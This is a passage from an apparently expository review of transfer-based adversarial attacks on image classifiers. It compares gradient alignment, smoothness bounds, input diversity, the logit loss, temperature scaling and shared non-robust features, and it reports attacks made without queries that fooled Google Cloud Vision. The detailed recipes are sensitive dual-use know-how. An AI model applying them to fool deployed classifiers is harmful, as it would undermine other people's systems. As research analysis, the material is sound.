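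Across surrogate-victim pairs, the cosine correlated significantly with the victim's error rate under the transfer attack divided by its error rate under a white-box attack, which is the ratio it should predict according to the formula. The cosine also correlated with the similarity between the perturbations made on the two models, but that is weaker evidence. For linear models under a Euclidean budget, the perturbation is just the gradient scaled to a fixed length, so comparing perturbations mostly means comparing the gradients again.

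Random forests show that transfer doesn't require aligned gradients. A random forest combines decision trees that compare single features with thresholds. Its output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Attacks computed on most of the surrogates still fooled the forests with small changes to the digits. One tree separated eights from nines by whether a certain pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests resisted the malware attacks much better, because those attacks could change only a few features. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, digits altered to fool a convolutional network also fooled random forests 74 percent of the time, but fooled other convolutional networks of the same design only 8 percent of the time.

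### Undertrained and realigned surrogates

If smooth, stable surrogates are better, stopping training early might help an attacker. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, trained five network designs on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs and used checkpoints saved along the way as surrogates. With MI-FGSM and a budget of about 13, the best undertrained ResNet-18 reduced the accuracy of another ResNet-18 to 2.2 percent and that of a GoogLeNet to 5.6 percent, compared with 15.6 and 26.6 percent for the fully trained surrogate. On ImageNet, undertraining helped four of the five designs but not MobileNetV2.

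For every pair of networks, a higher cosine between their gradients was associated with lower accuracy under attack. The cosines rose sharply after pass 30, when transfer also improved. But in many pairs the cosine then stayed high until the end of training, while transfer got worse again. Miller and Vosoughi therefore also measured the curvature of the surrogate's loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes nearby. In all five designs, the curvature was clearly lower at the best stage for transfer than at the end of training.

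A regression on the cosine, its square and the curvature explained 68 percent of the variance in the victims' accuracy. That figure overstates how much the cosine and curvature explain, because the regression also gave each surrogate design its own constant. The very low p-values are weak evidence too, because versions of a network saved a few training passes apart are hardly independent observations.

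The study also found that MI-FGSM outperformed I-FGSM by more when the surrogate's loss was more curved, with an average correlation of 0.86. Miller and Vosoughi took this as a sign that momentum helps the attack escape local maxima, which should be more common where the loss is more curved. But curvature also makes derivatives change sign from step to step, so perturbation size could explain the correlation equally well.

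Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, changed the angle more directly. They trained an already trained surrogate for one more pass on ImageNet to bring its output probabilities closer to those of a second network, the witness. The cosine between the gradients of a ResNet-50 surrogate and a ResNet-18 witness rose from 0.043 to 0.096, and for two vision transformers it rose from 0.026 to 0.063. The table shows how often untargeted adversarial images from the ResNet-50 fooled various victims, at a budget of only 4.

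| Victim | Original ResNet-50 | After alignment with ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 44.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG-19 | 43.5% | 67.9% |
| Inception v3 | 36.1% | 55.2% |
| Swin (a transformer) | 22.7% | 32.3% |
| ViT-B | 18.9% | 20.5% |

The gain is largest on models with the witness's architecture and almost disappears on ViT-B, as expected if the angle matters. But the extra training also made the surrogate smoother. The length of its gradient on attacked images fell from 0.453 to 0.171, and its largest curvature on clean images fell from 4.16 to 1.25. The gradient's length drops out of the formula, but the lower curvature may well have helped the attack. Because the angle and the smoothness changed together, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the angle.

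How a network is trained can affect the angle more than its architecture does. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of transfer attacks on defended models, averaged the cosine between models' gradients over 1,000 ImageNet images. Robust victims aligned better with robust surrogates than with ordinary ones, even when the robust surrogates had very different designs and sizes. An attacker therefore can't choose the best-aligned surrogate by guessing the victim's architecture alone.

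### Bounds that combine angle and smoothness

The models studied in 2016 had decision boundaries that lay close together, even though their gradients were almost at right angles. *TRS* (2021), which proposes a way to train groups of networks that resist transfer, explains how both can be true. Two boundaries can zigzag around the same path, staying very close together while their slopes differ at nearly every point. An image that moves far enough crosses both. If the losses are smooth, the boundaries can't zigzag like this, and gradients at right angles do keep attacks from transferring.

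The paper turns this into bounds on the probability P that a targeted attack transfers. Call a loss β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. For an attack that always succeeds on the surrogate, the lower bound is

P ≥ 1 − (ηₛ + ηᵥ) − (ε + cₛ) / (cᵥ + ε) − ε / (cᵥ + ε) · √(2 − 2S)

Here ηₛ and ηᵥ are the error rates of the surrogate and the victim on unaltered images, S is the smallest cosine between their gradients over all images and labels, and cₛ and cᵥ are constants that each depend on β and one model's loss. The bound rises with S, so more similar gradients guarantee more transfer.

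For ImageNet networks, however, the bound guarantees nothing. *TRS* treats cᵥ as small, which makes the last term roughly √(2 − 2S). When S = 0.02, that term is about 1.4, and subtracting it from 1 already gives a negative number. The bound could be positive only if the cosine were above 0.5, more than ten times what Liu and colleagues measured.

The upper bound is

P ≤ (ξₛ + ξᵥ) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S′)/2)) − βε²)

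The bound holds as long as the denominator is positive. The numerator adds the two models' average losses on unaltered images, ℓ is the smallest loss that either model gives the target class before the attack, B is the largest gradient length, and S′ is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients. If ℓ = 8, εB = 3, the numerator is 1 and there is no curvature, the upper limit on the transfer rate is 50 percent for identical gradients and 35 percent for gradients at right angles. If the curvature term βε² is 2 instead, the limit for right angles rises above 100 percent and rules out nothing. So the bounds support the idea that smoothness matters alongside the angle, but they are too loose to predict the transfer rate of any real pair of models.

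The experiments in *TRS* are more informative. Adam and colleagues had trained networks to have dissimilar gradients and argued that the cosine between gradients was by itself a significant cause of transfer. *TRS* compared groups of CIFAR-10 networks trained only for dissimilar gradients with groups also trained for smoothness. It used white-box attacks on each whole group, which test how easily one perturbation can fool several networks together. With dissimilar gradients alone, a group kept 56.1 percent accuracy against FGSM at a budget of 0.02 of the pixel range, but 0.0 percent against 50 steps of MI-FGSM at half that budget. With the smoothness term added, it kept 44.2 and 51.5 percent respectively. Dissimilar gradients at the original image therefore protected the group against a single-step attack but not against an iterative one.

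### The gradient turns during the attack

The formula describes the first step from the original image, and a surrogate's gradient can change direction soon after. Jiang and Chen measured the cosine between a network's gradient at a photograph and its gradient after adding random noise of at most 1 to each pixel value. The cosine averaged 0.64 for ResNet-50, an angle of about 50 degrees, and only 0.36 for the transformer Swin-B. Adversarially trained networks mostly scored 0.98 or more. An ordinary attack step of 1.6 is larger than this noise, so the cosine between the surrogate's and victim's gradients at the original image may have little to do with the direction of the second and later steps.

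Jiang and Chen then tested whether alignment predicts the effect of input diversity, which randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation. With MI-FGSM and an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, input diversity raised the average error rate of four ImageNet victim models from 44.0 to 58.6 percent, but it lowered the rate from 76.0 to 65.7 percent when the surrogate was an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

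For eight pairs of surrogate and victim, one experiment compared whether input diversity changed the attack's outcome on each of 500 images with how it changed the cosine between the signs of the two models' gradients. The change in the cosine at the original image had no detectable relation to the outcome in any pair. When the change was averaged over all ten steps of the attack, the relation was significant in all eight pairs, but the median correlation was only 0.22, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variance.

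Even the victim's own margin between the true class and its rivals, which no outside attacker could measure, correlated with these outcomes at only 0.34 when summed over the whole attack. For whole pairs of models, however, the change in average alignment always had the same sign as the change in the error rate. The angle along the attack path therefore helps predict how the error rate over a thousand images will change, but it is of very little use for predicting the outcome on a single image.

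### Predicting a single image

An attacker who gets only one try needs to know whether that particular image will fool the victim. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici gave the attacker the victim's design, training data and training procedure, so that only the random starting weights differed. They made 100 adversarial versions of each of 1,000 MNIST digits on one network, then tried them on 100 victim networks.

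On average, a version fooled 8 percent of the victims, and 2 percent gave it the same wrong class as the surrogate did. On CIFAR-10, with 100 source images and VGG-19 networks, the figures were 36 and 23 percent. Katzir and Elovici call it a targeted success when the wrong classes match, but the attacker had not chosen the class in advance. Most of these images were probably assigned to the closest wrong class. Reaching a distant class would be harder, so even 2 percent is probably too high an estimate for real targeted attacks on these digits.

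Some source images were much easier to attack than others. On MNIST, the share of victims fooled had a standard deviation of 0.02 among versions of the same digit and 0.18 among all versions of all digits. An attacker with several networks of their own could therefore pick out the easy digits. Predicting which victims an image will fool is harder. When Katzir and Elovici repeated the CIFAR-10 attack from a second surrogate that differed only in its starting weights, the two surrogates' images had the same outcome on a victim about 80 percent of the time. Most of that agreement came from images that fooled no victim, and without them it fell to 27 percent for errors and 14 percent for matching labels.

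Katzir and Elovici's evidence is too narrow to support their conclusions that predicting the transfer of a single image is practically impossible and that transfer is not much of a threat to real systems. Their attack moves along the surrogate's decision boundary and produces images that lie only just beyond it, so a model with a slightly different boundary can still classify them correctly. MI-FGSM uses its whole perturbation budget to raise the surrogate's loss as much as it can, and its untargeted images transfer much more often. MEF fools VGG-16 95 percent of the time, so a prediction of success for every image would rarely be wrong. When a targeted attack succeeds only a few percent of the time, the attacker would have to pick out the rare images that work, and none of these measurements makes that possible without access to the victim.

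## More iterations and a different loss, 2020 to 2021

After 2017, researchers usually ran targeted attacks for 20 steps or fewer and used the cross-entropy loss of the target class. Changing both choices raised the targeted transfer rate from 27 to 73 percent at the usual budget of 16, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and another convolutional network, DenseNet-121, as the victim. Both attacks also resized the image at random, which improves targeted transfer far more than momentum does.

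### A gradient that fades

Li, Deng and colleagues (2020) argued against cross-entropy in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*. As the attack succeeds, the surrogate's probability p for the target class rises towards 1, so the loss's derivative with respect to the target's logit, p − 1, shrinks towards 0. The gradient with respect to the pixels, averaged over ten images, also shrank over the attack's 20 steps.

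Li and colleagues argue that this spoils momentum. If the late gradients are tiny, the running sum consists mostly of early ones, and the attack keeps moving in an old direction when it should be correcting course. They call this "noise curing". An untargeted attack may even benefit from a fixed direction, because it only has to leave the true class, but a targeted attack has to reach one particular region.

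However, MI-FGSM normalises each gradient, so late gradients already get the same weight as early ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that successive steps still have a high cosine similarity. Momentum would produce that anyway, as with the similar measurement in 2017. The fading could matter more in their own algorithm, because its published listing adds the raw gradients. Other things being equal, a gradient computed at p = 0.99 counts only a fiftieth as much there as one computed at p = 0.5.

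Their remedy is a loss whose gradient is supposed to grow as the attack nears the target. It uses the Poincaré ball, a model of curved space inside a ball of radius 1, where distances grow without limit towards the surface:

d(u, v) = arccosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) )

Here u is the surrogate's list of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values. The point v represents the target class, with 0.9999 in the target's place and 0 everywhere else. (A 1 would put v on the surface, infinitely far from every other point.)

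With 1,000 classes, though, u probably stays far from the surface. If the target's logit is 30 and the other 999 have an average absolute value of 1.5, the target's entry in u is 30 / 1,528.5, or about 0.02. That puts u near the centre of the ball, where the distance isn't unusually steep. A likelier benefit is that this loss doesn't use the softmax, so raising the target's logit still lowers the loss when p is almost 1.

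Li and colleagues also thought that targeted attacks did too little to leave the true class, so they added a triplet loss:

[ D(target) − D(true) + γ ]₊,  D(c) = 1 − |z_c| / ‖z‖₂

The subscript plus sign means that negative values count as zero, and γ is 0.007. For positive logits, substituting D shows that the term is zero once the target's logit exceeds the true class's by 0.007 times the length of the logit vector. If that length is 60, a lead of 0.42 is enough. The triplet loss therefore has no effect once the surrogate's logit for the target is slightly higher than its logit for the true class, which happens early in most successful attacks.

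The tests ran each attack for 20 steps on five surrogates, with a sixth network as the victim. On average over six choices of victim, cross-entropy with random resizing reached the target for 29.1 percent of the images. The Poincaré loss reached 35.9 percent, and adding the triplet loss (Po+Trip) raised this to 38.0 percent. This small gain is consistent with the triplet loss soon switching off.

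### Resizing, blurring and momentum

Input diversity, or DI, the random resizing and padding that Jiang and Chen tested, comes from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. With probability 0.5 at each step, the attack resizes the 299 by 299 image to a random width of 299 to 329 pixels, then pads it with zeros at random around the edges to make 330 by 330. If T is this random operation, the untargeted step is

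xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(T(xₜ), y)) }

The gradient passes back through the resizing, so the attack still changes the original pixels. MI-FGSM can use these gradients too.

The idea comes from data augmentation, in which researchers train a network on altered copies of each photograph so that it doesn't memorise accidental details. A perturbation that works only at one size and position probably relies on accidental details of the surrogate. Xie and colleagues also tried rotating and flipping the image, but resizing and padding produced the attacks that transferred best.

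TI, for translation-invariant, is a later method from Dong and colleagues. It aims to average the gradients of many slightly shifted copies of the image. A network should respond in much the same way when a picture moves by a few pixels, so the gradient for a shifted copy is roughly a shifted copy of the gradient. The attack can therefore compute one gradient and blur it with a small kernel W:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y*))

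This is the targeted form, and the asterisk between W and the gradient stands for convolution. Blurring helps most against adversarially trained networks. In Li and colleagues' tests on three such networks, cross-entropy attacks reached the target for 0.5 to 1.1 percent of the images with resizing and 6.1 to 13.7 percent with blurring. Po+Trip raised the range for blurring to between 8.4 and 18.1 percent.

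For untargeted attacks, resizing and momentum are about equally useful. Xie and colleagues tested 12 pairs of ordinary networks at a budget of 15, and I-FGSM's average transfer rate was 15.6 percent. Resizing alone raised this to 36.9 percent, momentum alone to 41.4 percent, and the two together to 65.3 percent.

Targeted attacks behave differently. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) tested momentum, blurring and resizing separately, running targeted attacks with cross-entropy loss for up to 300 iterations. Momentum and blurring hardly improved the poor success rate, but resizing improved it substantially. Combining all three worked best.

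Zhao and colleagues explain that momentum steadies the direction of the steps but doesn't make it more accurate for a particular class. This makes sense because the running sum averages out differences between steps, but any consistent difference between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's remains, since it is in every term.

The explanation also fits the evidence that momentum works largely by making perturbations bigger. A bigger perturbation can easily push an image out of its class without moving it towards a particular one, and in 2016 Liu and colleagues had found that larger distortions did not improve targeted transfer. The explanation is plausible, but Zhao and colleagues haven't tested it, because they did not directly measure how accurate the direction of each step was, for instance as the cosine between the step and the victim's gradient towards the target class.

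They also suggest that resizing does better than blurring because DI draws a new transformation at every step, while TI uses the same kernel throughout. Another possible reason is that TI imitates only shifts, whereas DI also changes the image's size. When Jiang and Chen separated the two parts of DI, resizing had about four times the effect of shifting. However, they were studying untargeted attacks, specifically the harm that DI does when the surrogate is adversarially trained, so their result is only weak evidence that TI leaves out the more important part.

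### Three hundred iterations

Zhao and colleagues also replaced cross-entropy with what they call the logit loss:

L = −zₜ

Here zₜ is the logit of the target class t. The attack raises this logit and ignores every other class. The next table shows targeted transfer rates for the three losses after 20, 100 and 300 iterations, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and each loss combined with momentum, resizing and blurring.

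| Victim | Loss | 20 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | Po+Trip | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
| VGG-16 | Po+Trip | 18.8% | 34.2% | 34.4% |
| VGG-16 | Logit | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| Inception v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
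| Inception v3 | Po+Trip | 2.9% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| Inception v3 | Logit | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |

After 20 iterations on DenseNet-121, the losses have success rates within three points of one another. Running the attack for longer adds 16 points with cross-entropy and 43 with the logit loss. An experiment that stopped at 20 iterations would therefore have shown little reason to prefer the logit loss.

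The need for extra iterations may also explain why Sangxia Huang's random distortions made targeted attacks worse in the 2017 competition. Finding a perturbation that works at many sizes and positions is harder, and the competition allowed only 500 seconds per 100 images. On newer hardware, Zhao and colleagues needed about three seconds per image for 300 iterations. They argue that there is no realistic reason to limit an attacker to 20 iterations.

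More iterations don't always help, however. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, cross-entropy reached the target for 0.5 percent of the images after 20 iterations and 0.1 percent after 300. With the logit loss, the rate rose from 3.6 to 13.2 percent. Inception v3 was a difficult victim and also a poor surrogate, with a best targeted success rate of 5.3 percent on any other network. Zhao and colleagues suspect that ResNet and DenseNet make better surrogates because of their skip connections, which let signals bypass layers, and that Inception's unusual design makes it hard to attack. They did not test either idea.

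For transformers, more iterations may even reduce targeted transfer. In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) used ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and DeiT-B, another vision transformer, as the victim. They stopped at 20 iterations because the images overfitted the surrogate after that. With the logit loss, the targeted success rate fell from 1.6 percent after ten iterations to 1.1 percent after 20.

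Longer runs also reversed the ranking of Po+Trip and cross-entropy. In an ensemble test with the same six ordinary networks that Li and colleagues had used, Zhao and colleagues found that the average targeted success rate after 20 iterations was 51.6 percent with cross-entropy and 56.8 percent with Po+Trip. After 100 iterations, it was 87.7 percent with cross-entropy, 84.4 percent with Po+Trip and 88.1 percent with the logit loss. The surrogates included close relatives of the victim, which made the task easy enough for all three losses to do well. When Zhao and colleagues used only surrogates with designs unlike the victim's, the logit loss was clearly the best, and Po+Trip sometimes did worse than cross-entropy.

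Even the 51.6 percent for cross-entropy is far above the 29.1 percent that Li and colleagues reported for 20 steps with resizing. One possible cause is that Zhao and colleagues combined resizing with blurring. Another possible cause is the step size. Li and colleagues used steps of 0.8, so a pixel could reach the limit of 16 only if all 20 steps went in the same direction, while Zhao and colleagues' steps of 2 could reach it in eight.

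Po+Trip uses only the sign of the gradient, so its steps don't get larger as its gradients grow. This contradicts Zhao and colleagues' explanation that the attack is weak because its growing gradients make the steps too large and cause it to overshoot. The use of sign steps also casts doubt on the usual explanation for the logit loss.

### What remains after the sign

Zhao and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, blame cross-entropy's weakness on its fading gradient. The derivative of the logit loss with respect to the target's logit is always −1, so this attack can keep improving when cross-entropy has stalled. To check this, we need the full gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the target class:

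L = −log pₜ = −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Its derivative is pₜ − 1 for the target's logit and pᵢ for the logit of any other class i. The attack moves against the gradient with respect to the pixels, which by the chain rule gives the direction

−∇ₓL = (1 − pₜ) · ∇zₜ − Σᵢ≠ₜ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

The probabilities of the other classes add up to 1 − pₜ, so we can take out that factor:

−∇ₓL = (1 − pₜ) · [ ∇zₜ − Σᵢ≠ₜ qᵢ · ∇zᵢ ],  qᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pₜ)

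Each weight qᵢ is class i's share of the probability not assigned to the target. Minimising cross-entropy therefore raises the target's logit and lowers a weighted average of the other classes' logits. The factor in front shrinks as pₜ approaches 1, but it is positive and scales every pixel's derivative equally, so taking the sign or dividing by the L1 norm removes it. The logit loss gives the direction ∇zₜ, so after normalisation the two losses differ only in that cross-entropy also lowers the weighted average of the other logits.

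Suppose that raising one pixel by one unit would increase the target's logit by 0.3 and that of its only serious competitor by 0.1, while raising a second pixel by one unit would increase them by 0.1 and 0.4. The target's change minus the competitor's is 0.2 for the first pixel and −0.3 for the second, so cross-entropy raises the first and lowers the second. Cross-entropy multiplies these differences by 1 − pₜ, which gives (0.1, −0.15) at pₜ = 0.5 and (0.0002, −0.0003) at pₜ = 0.999, but the signs stay the same. The logit loss raises both pixels because each increases the target's logit.

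| One-unit step | Change in target's logit | Change in competitor's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Logit loss | +0.4 | +0.5 |

On the surrogate, the cross-entropy step is better here, widening the target's lead by 0.5 while the logit loss narrows it by 0.1. But the target's main competitor may be a different class on the victim. In that case, the cross-entropy step achieves only half of the possible gain in the target's logit because it also suppresses a class that isn't the main competitor there.

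Fading can still cause harm through rounding. Computers usually store these numbers in single precision, where the values just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. If only two classes matter, a lead of 20 gives the competitor a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the computer rounds pₜ to 1. A program that computes pₜ − 1 by subtraction then gets zero and loses the push towards the target, although the small push against the competitor remains. At a lead of 10, the competitor's probability is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, hundreds of times the spacing, so rounding hardly matters.

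The cancellation also depends on normalising each gradient before adding it to the running sum. Zhao and colleagues include this normalisation in their formula. If their code instead adds raw gradients, as Li and colleagues' listing does, late gradients would indeed count for less under cross-entropy.

One of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons supports the explanation based on gradient direction. The C&W loss, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, is the highest competing logit minus the target's logit. Its gradient doesn't contain the factor 1 − pₜ, but minimizing the loss also lowers the strongest competitor's logit. It transferred much worse than the logit loss, whether or not the attack stopped once the target led by a set margin, and early in the run it was even worse than cross-entropy. If fading were the main problem, the C&W loss without a set margin should have done about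 as well as the logit loss. Zhao and colleagues suggest that suppressing other classes interferes with raising the target's logit.

### Dividing the logits by a temperature

Weng and colleagues measured the logit margin, the target's logit minus those of its competitors. With cross-entropy on ResNet-50, the margin averaged over 50 images rose quickly and then levelled off. The logits later fell together while the margin stayed the same. The margin also levelled off with Po+Trip, which is unsurprising because that loss depends only on the relative sizes of the logits, so multiplying them all by ten would leave it unchanged. With the logit loss, both the target's logit and the margin kept growing for all 300 iterations.

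To keep the margin growing under cross-entropy, they divided all logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. The direction becomes

−∇ₓL = ((1 − pₜ) / T) · [ ∇zₜ − Σᵢ≠ₜ qᵢ · ∇zᵢ ]

with probabilities computed from z/T. The sign removes the new factor as well, so with normalised gradients the temperature matters only through the weights qᵢ. If three competitors have logits of 15, 10 and 5, their weights are 0.993, 0.007 and almost 0 at T = 1. At T = 5 they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A higher temperature therefore spreads the push over more classes.

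At a very high temperature, all competing classes get nearly equal weight in the gradient. Weng and colleagues point out that the last layer's weight vectors nearly sum to zero across all classes, so the average push against the competitors almost vanishes and the gradient points in nearly the same direction as that of the logit loss. The table gives targeted transfer rates to DenseNet-121 after 300 iterations.

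| Loss | From ResNet-50 | From VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 42.7% | 0.3% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 67.7% | 1.6% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8% | 7.8% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 77.0% | 11.7% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 74.3% | 13.8% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 100 | 72.3% | 13.9% |
| Logit loss | 71.8% | 13.9% |

As predicted, the results at T = 100 nearly match those of the logit loss. But with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, T = 5 beats both. The logit loss's gradient never fades, so fading can't explain why it does worse than cross-entropy at T = 5. It seems to help to push moderately against many competing classes, and to do harm to concentrate, as usual, on the competing class that the surrogate scores highest. This interpretation again assumes that the code normalises the gradients, because otherwise a higher temperature would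 also keep the gradients from fading in later iterations.

Weng and colleagues attribute the levelling off of the margin to vanishing gradients. That explanation is undermined by the fact that sign steps ignore the gradient's size, which they themselves rely on to show that a high temperature is equivalent to the logit loss. A more likely cause is that cross-entropy pushes down whichever competing class is strongest at the moment, so successive steps partly undo one another as different classes become the strongest.

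A larger margin does seem useful, since only part of it is likely to carry over to the victim model, but it can't be the whole explanation. On ResNet-50, T = 20 raised the target's logit higher than T = 5 did but transferred slightly less well. Weng and colleagues also tried a loss that measures only the angle between the image's last-layer features and the target class's weights, with no reward for larger logits. From ResNet-50, this loss reached 77.2 percent on DenseNet-121, more than the logit loss did, but from VGG-16 it reached only 0.5 percent.

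The temperature hardly matters for untargeted attacks. With 20 iterations of MI-FGSM on ResNet-50, setting T = 5 raised the error rate on DenseNet-121 from 85.2 to 86.8 percent. An untargeted attack only has to lower the score of the true class, which both the surrogate and the victim predict for the clean image.

### Near and distant targets

Unlike Liu and colleagues in 2016, Zhao and colleagues compared near and distant targets. They ranked the classes by their probability for the unaltered image and chose targets from different places in the ranking. In slides for *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2022) give the example of a photograph of a tabby cat, for which the second-ranked class is tiger cat and the last is airplane.

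| Target's rank | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 58.4% | 75.0% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| 800th | 37.0% | 49.1% | 65.1% |
| 1000th | 25.1% | 38.2% | 52.8% |

A targeted attack can thus transfer about as well as an untargeted one if the target is the surrogate's most likely class after the true one. This supports the view that distance is a large part of the difficulty. The logit loss reduces the effect of distance but doesn't remove it, and even the least likely class transfers for about half of the images.

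Cross-entropy beats the logit loss only when the target is the second-ranked class, which fits the derivation above. The target's main competitor is then the true class on both the surrogate and the victim, so lowering the true class's logit on the surrogate also helps on the victim. For lower-ranked targets, the main competitor on the victim is harder to predict.

Weng and colleagues repeated the test from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. Their rates for the logit loss were within two points of the originals, but their cross-entropy rates were much lower than the originals, at 23.7 percent for the 500th class and 7.0 percent for the last. The 23.7 percent is hard to reconcile with their own result of 42.7 percent for the dataset's assigned targets, so the original cross-entropy figures are probably more reliable. The rate for the last class was 58.8 percent with T = 5 and 66.3 percent with the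 angle loss.

### Google Cloud Vision

To test the attacks on a commercial system, Zhao and colleagues took 100 images that Google Cloud Vision labelled correctly. They ran targeted attacks for 300 iterations, using ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception v3 together as surrogates. They sent no queries to Google while making the adversarial images.

The service returns up to ten labels, each with a confidence of at least 50 percent. Zhao and colleagues counted a targeted success if the target class appeared anywhere in this list, and an untargeted success if the true class was missing. Google's labels differ from ImageNet's, so the researchers accepted labels with a similar meaning.

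| Loss | Target among the labels | True class missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7% | 51% |
| Po+Trip | 8% | 44% |
| Logit | 18% | 51% |

Both columns describe the same targeted images, so the 51 percent is how often a targeted attack caused an error of any kind. An attack designed only to cause errors might well have done better. The logit loss more than doubled the targeted success rate of cross-entropy but caused errors no more often, which suggests that its advantage was in directing errors to the target class.

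The figures are rough because they come from only 100 images, but the logit loss's advantage over cross-entropy is probably real. Weng and colleagues repeated the test with their own random selection of 100 images. The logit loss produced the target class for 16 percent of them and removed the true class for 51 percent. Cross-entropy with T = 5 did about equally well, at 15 and 53 percent.

The targeted rate is no higher than the 18 percent that Liu and colleagues reported for Clarifai in 2016, but the two tests are hardly comparable. The earlier images were much more distorted, and the tests used different services and different rules for accepting a label.

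## Features that models share, and slightly robust surrogates

Gradient angles measure how closely two models agree, but they don't explain why separately trained networks agree. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that such networks learn many of the same faint patterns from their data. An attack that alters these patterns for one network therefore also alters them for the others. This explains untargeted transfer fairly easily, but explaining why targeted attacks rarely transfer requires the further assumption that networks weight the shared patterns differently. Related ideas about shared features led researchers to change the surrogate instead of the attack, which greatly increased targeted transfer.

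### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

In the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

Here E stands for the average over images. The feature is robustly useful if this still holds after the worst perturbation δ that the budget allows:

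E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature predicts the label on clean images but can stop predicting it once an attacker perturbs them. Suppose the label y times the feature's value f(x) averages 0.5. If a perturbation can shift f by at most 0.1, the average stays at 0.4 or above and the feature is robust. If a perturbation can shift f by 0.8, the attacker can lower the average to −0.3, so that the feature points to the wrong class on average.

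Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it is robust. But the definition of a non-robust feature is very broad. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all natural images, so every dataset has non-robust features by this definition. The evidence for the hypothesis therefore has to come from experiments.

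### Learning from images with the wrong labels

In the main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 training image a target class and ran 100 steps of a targeted attack on an ordinary ResNet-50. Spread evenly, the changes would have altered each pixel value by at most 2.3 on the 0 to 255 scale. They then relabelled every altered image with its target class, trained a new network on these images alone, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

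In one version the target was random, and in the other it was always the next class in the list, so every picture of a dog was labeled "frog". They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect.

| Labels in the training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, unaltered images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
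| Random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where the CIFAR-10 network got 43.7 percent of test images right and gave the shifted label (frog for a dog) only 16.2 percent of the time. A network that learned from the visible content would call dogs frogs and get almost every test image wrong, so this one must have learned mostly from the perturbations.

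A control experiment supports this. When the altered images came from an adversarially trained network, which should rely little on non-robust features, the new network gave the correct label 5.8 percent of the time and the shifted label 65.5 percent.

The result with random labels is less clear, because the same control still reached 25.2 percent, well above the 10 percent expected from guessing. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to published comments, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain how this can happen. A targeted attack may also push robust features slightly towards the target, and with random labels the visible content doesn't contradict that hint. In the next-class version, the robust features strongly indicate the wrong class, so they can't help.

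Other networks could learn the target class from targeted perturbations, so the perturbations must contain patterns that predict this class for networks other than the one used to produce them. But a network trained on relabelled images has little else to learn from, so it gives these patterns a lot of weight. An ordinary victim model weighs them against the visible content, which still shows a dog. It may well detect some evidence for "frog" without classifying the image as a frog.

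### Images built not to transfer

If shared patterns cause transfer, adversarial images made on ResNet-50 should most often fool the architectures that learn best from its perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class dataset and found this relation, both for errors of any kind and for targeted success. But five architectures are a small sample, and one that is unusually sensitive to faint patterns might learn well from the perturbations and be fooled often without resembling ResNet-50 in particular.

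Nakkiran approached the question from the other side and made targeted images that don't transfer. The attack minimises

L(f, x′, y*) + (1/10) · Σᵢ L(fᵢ, x′, y)

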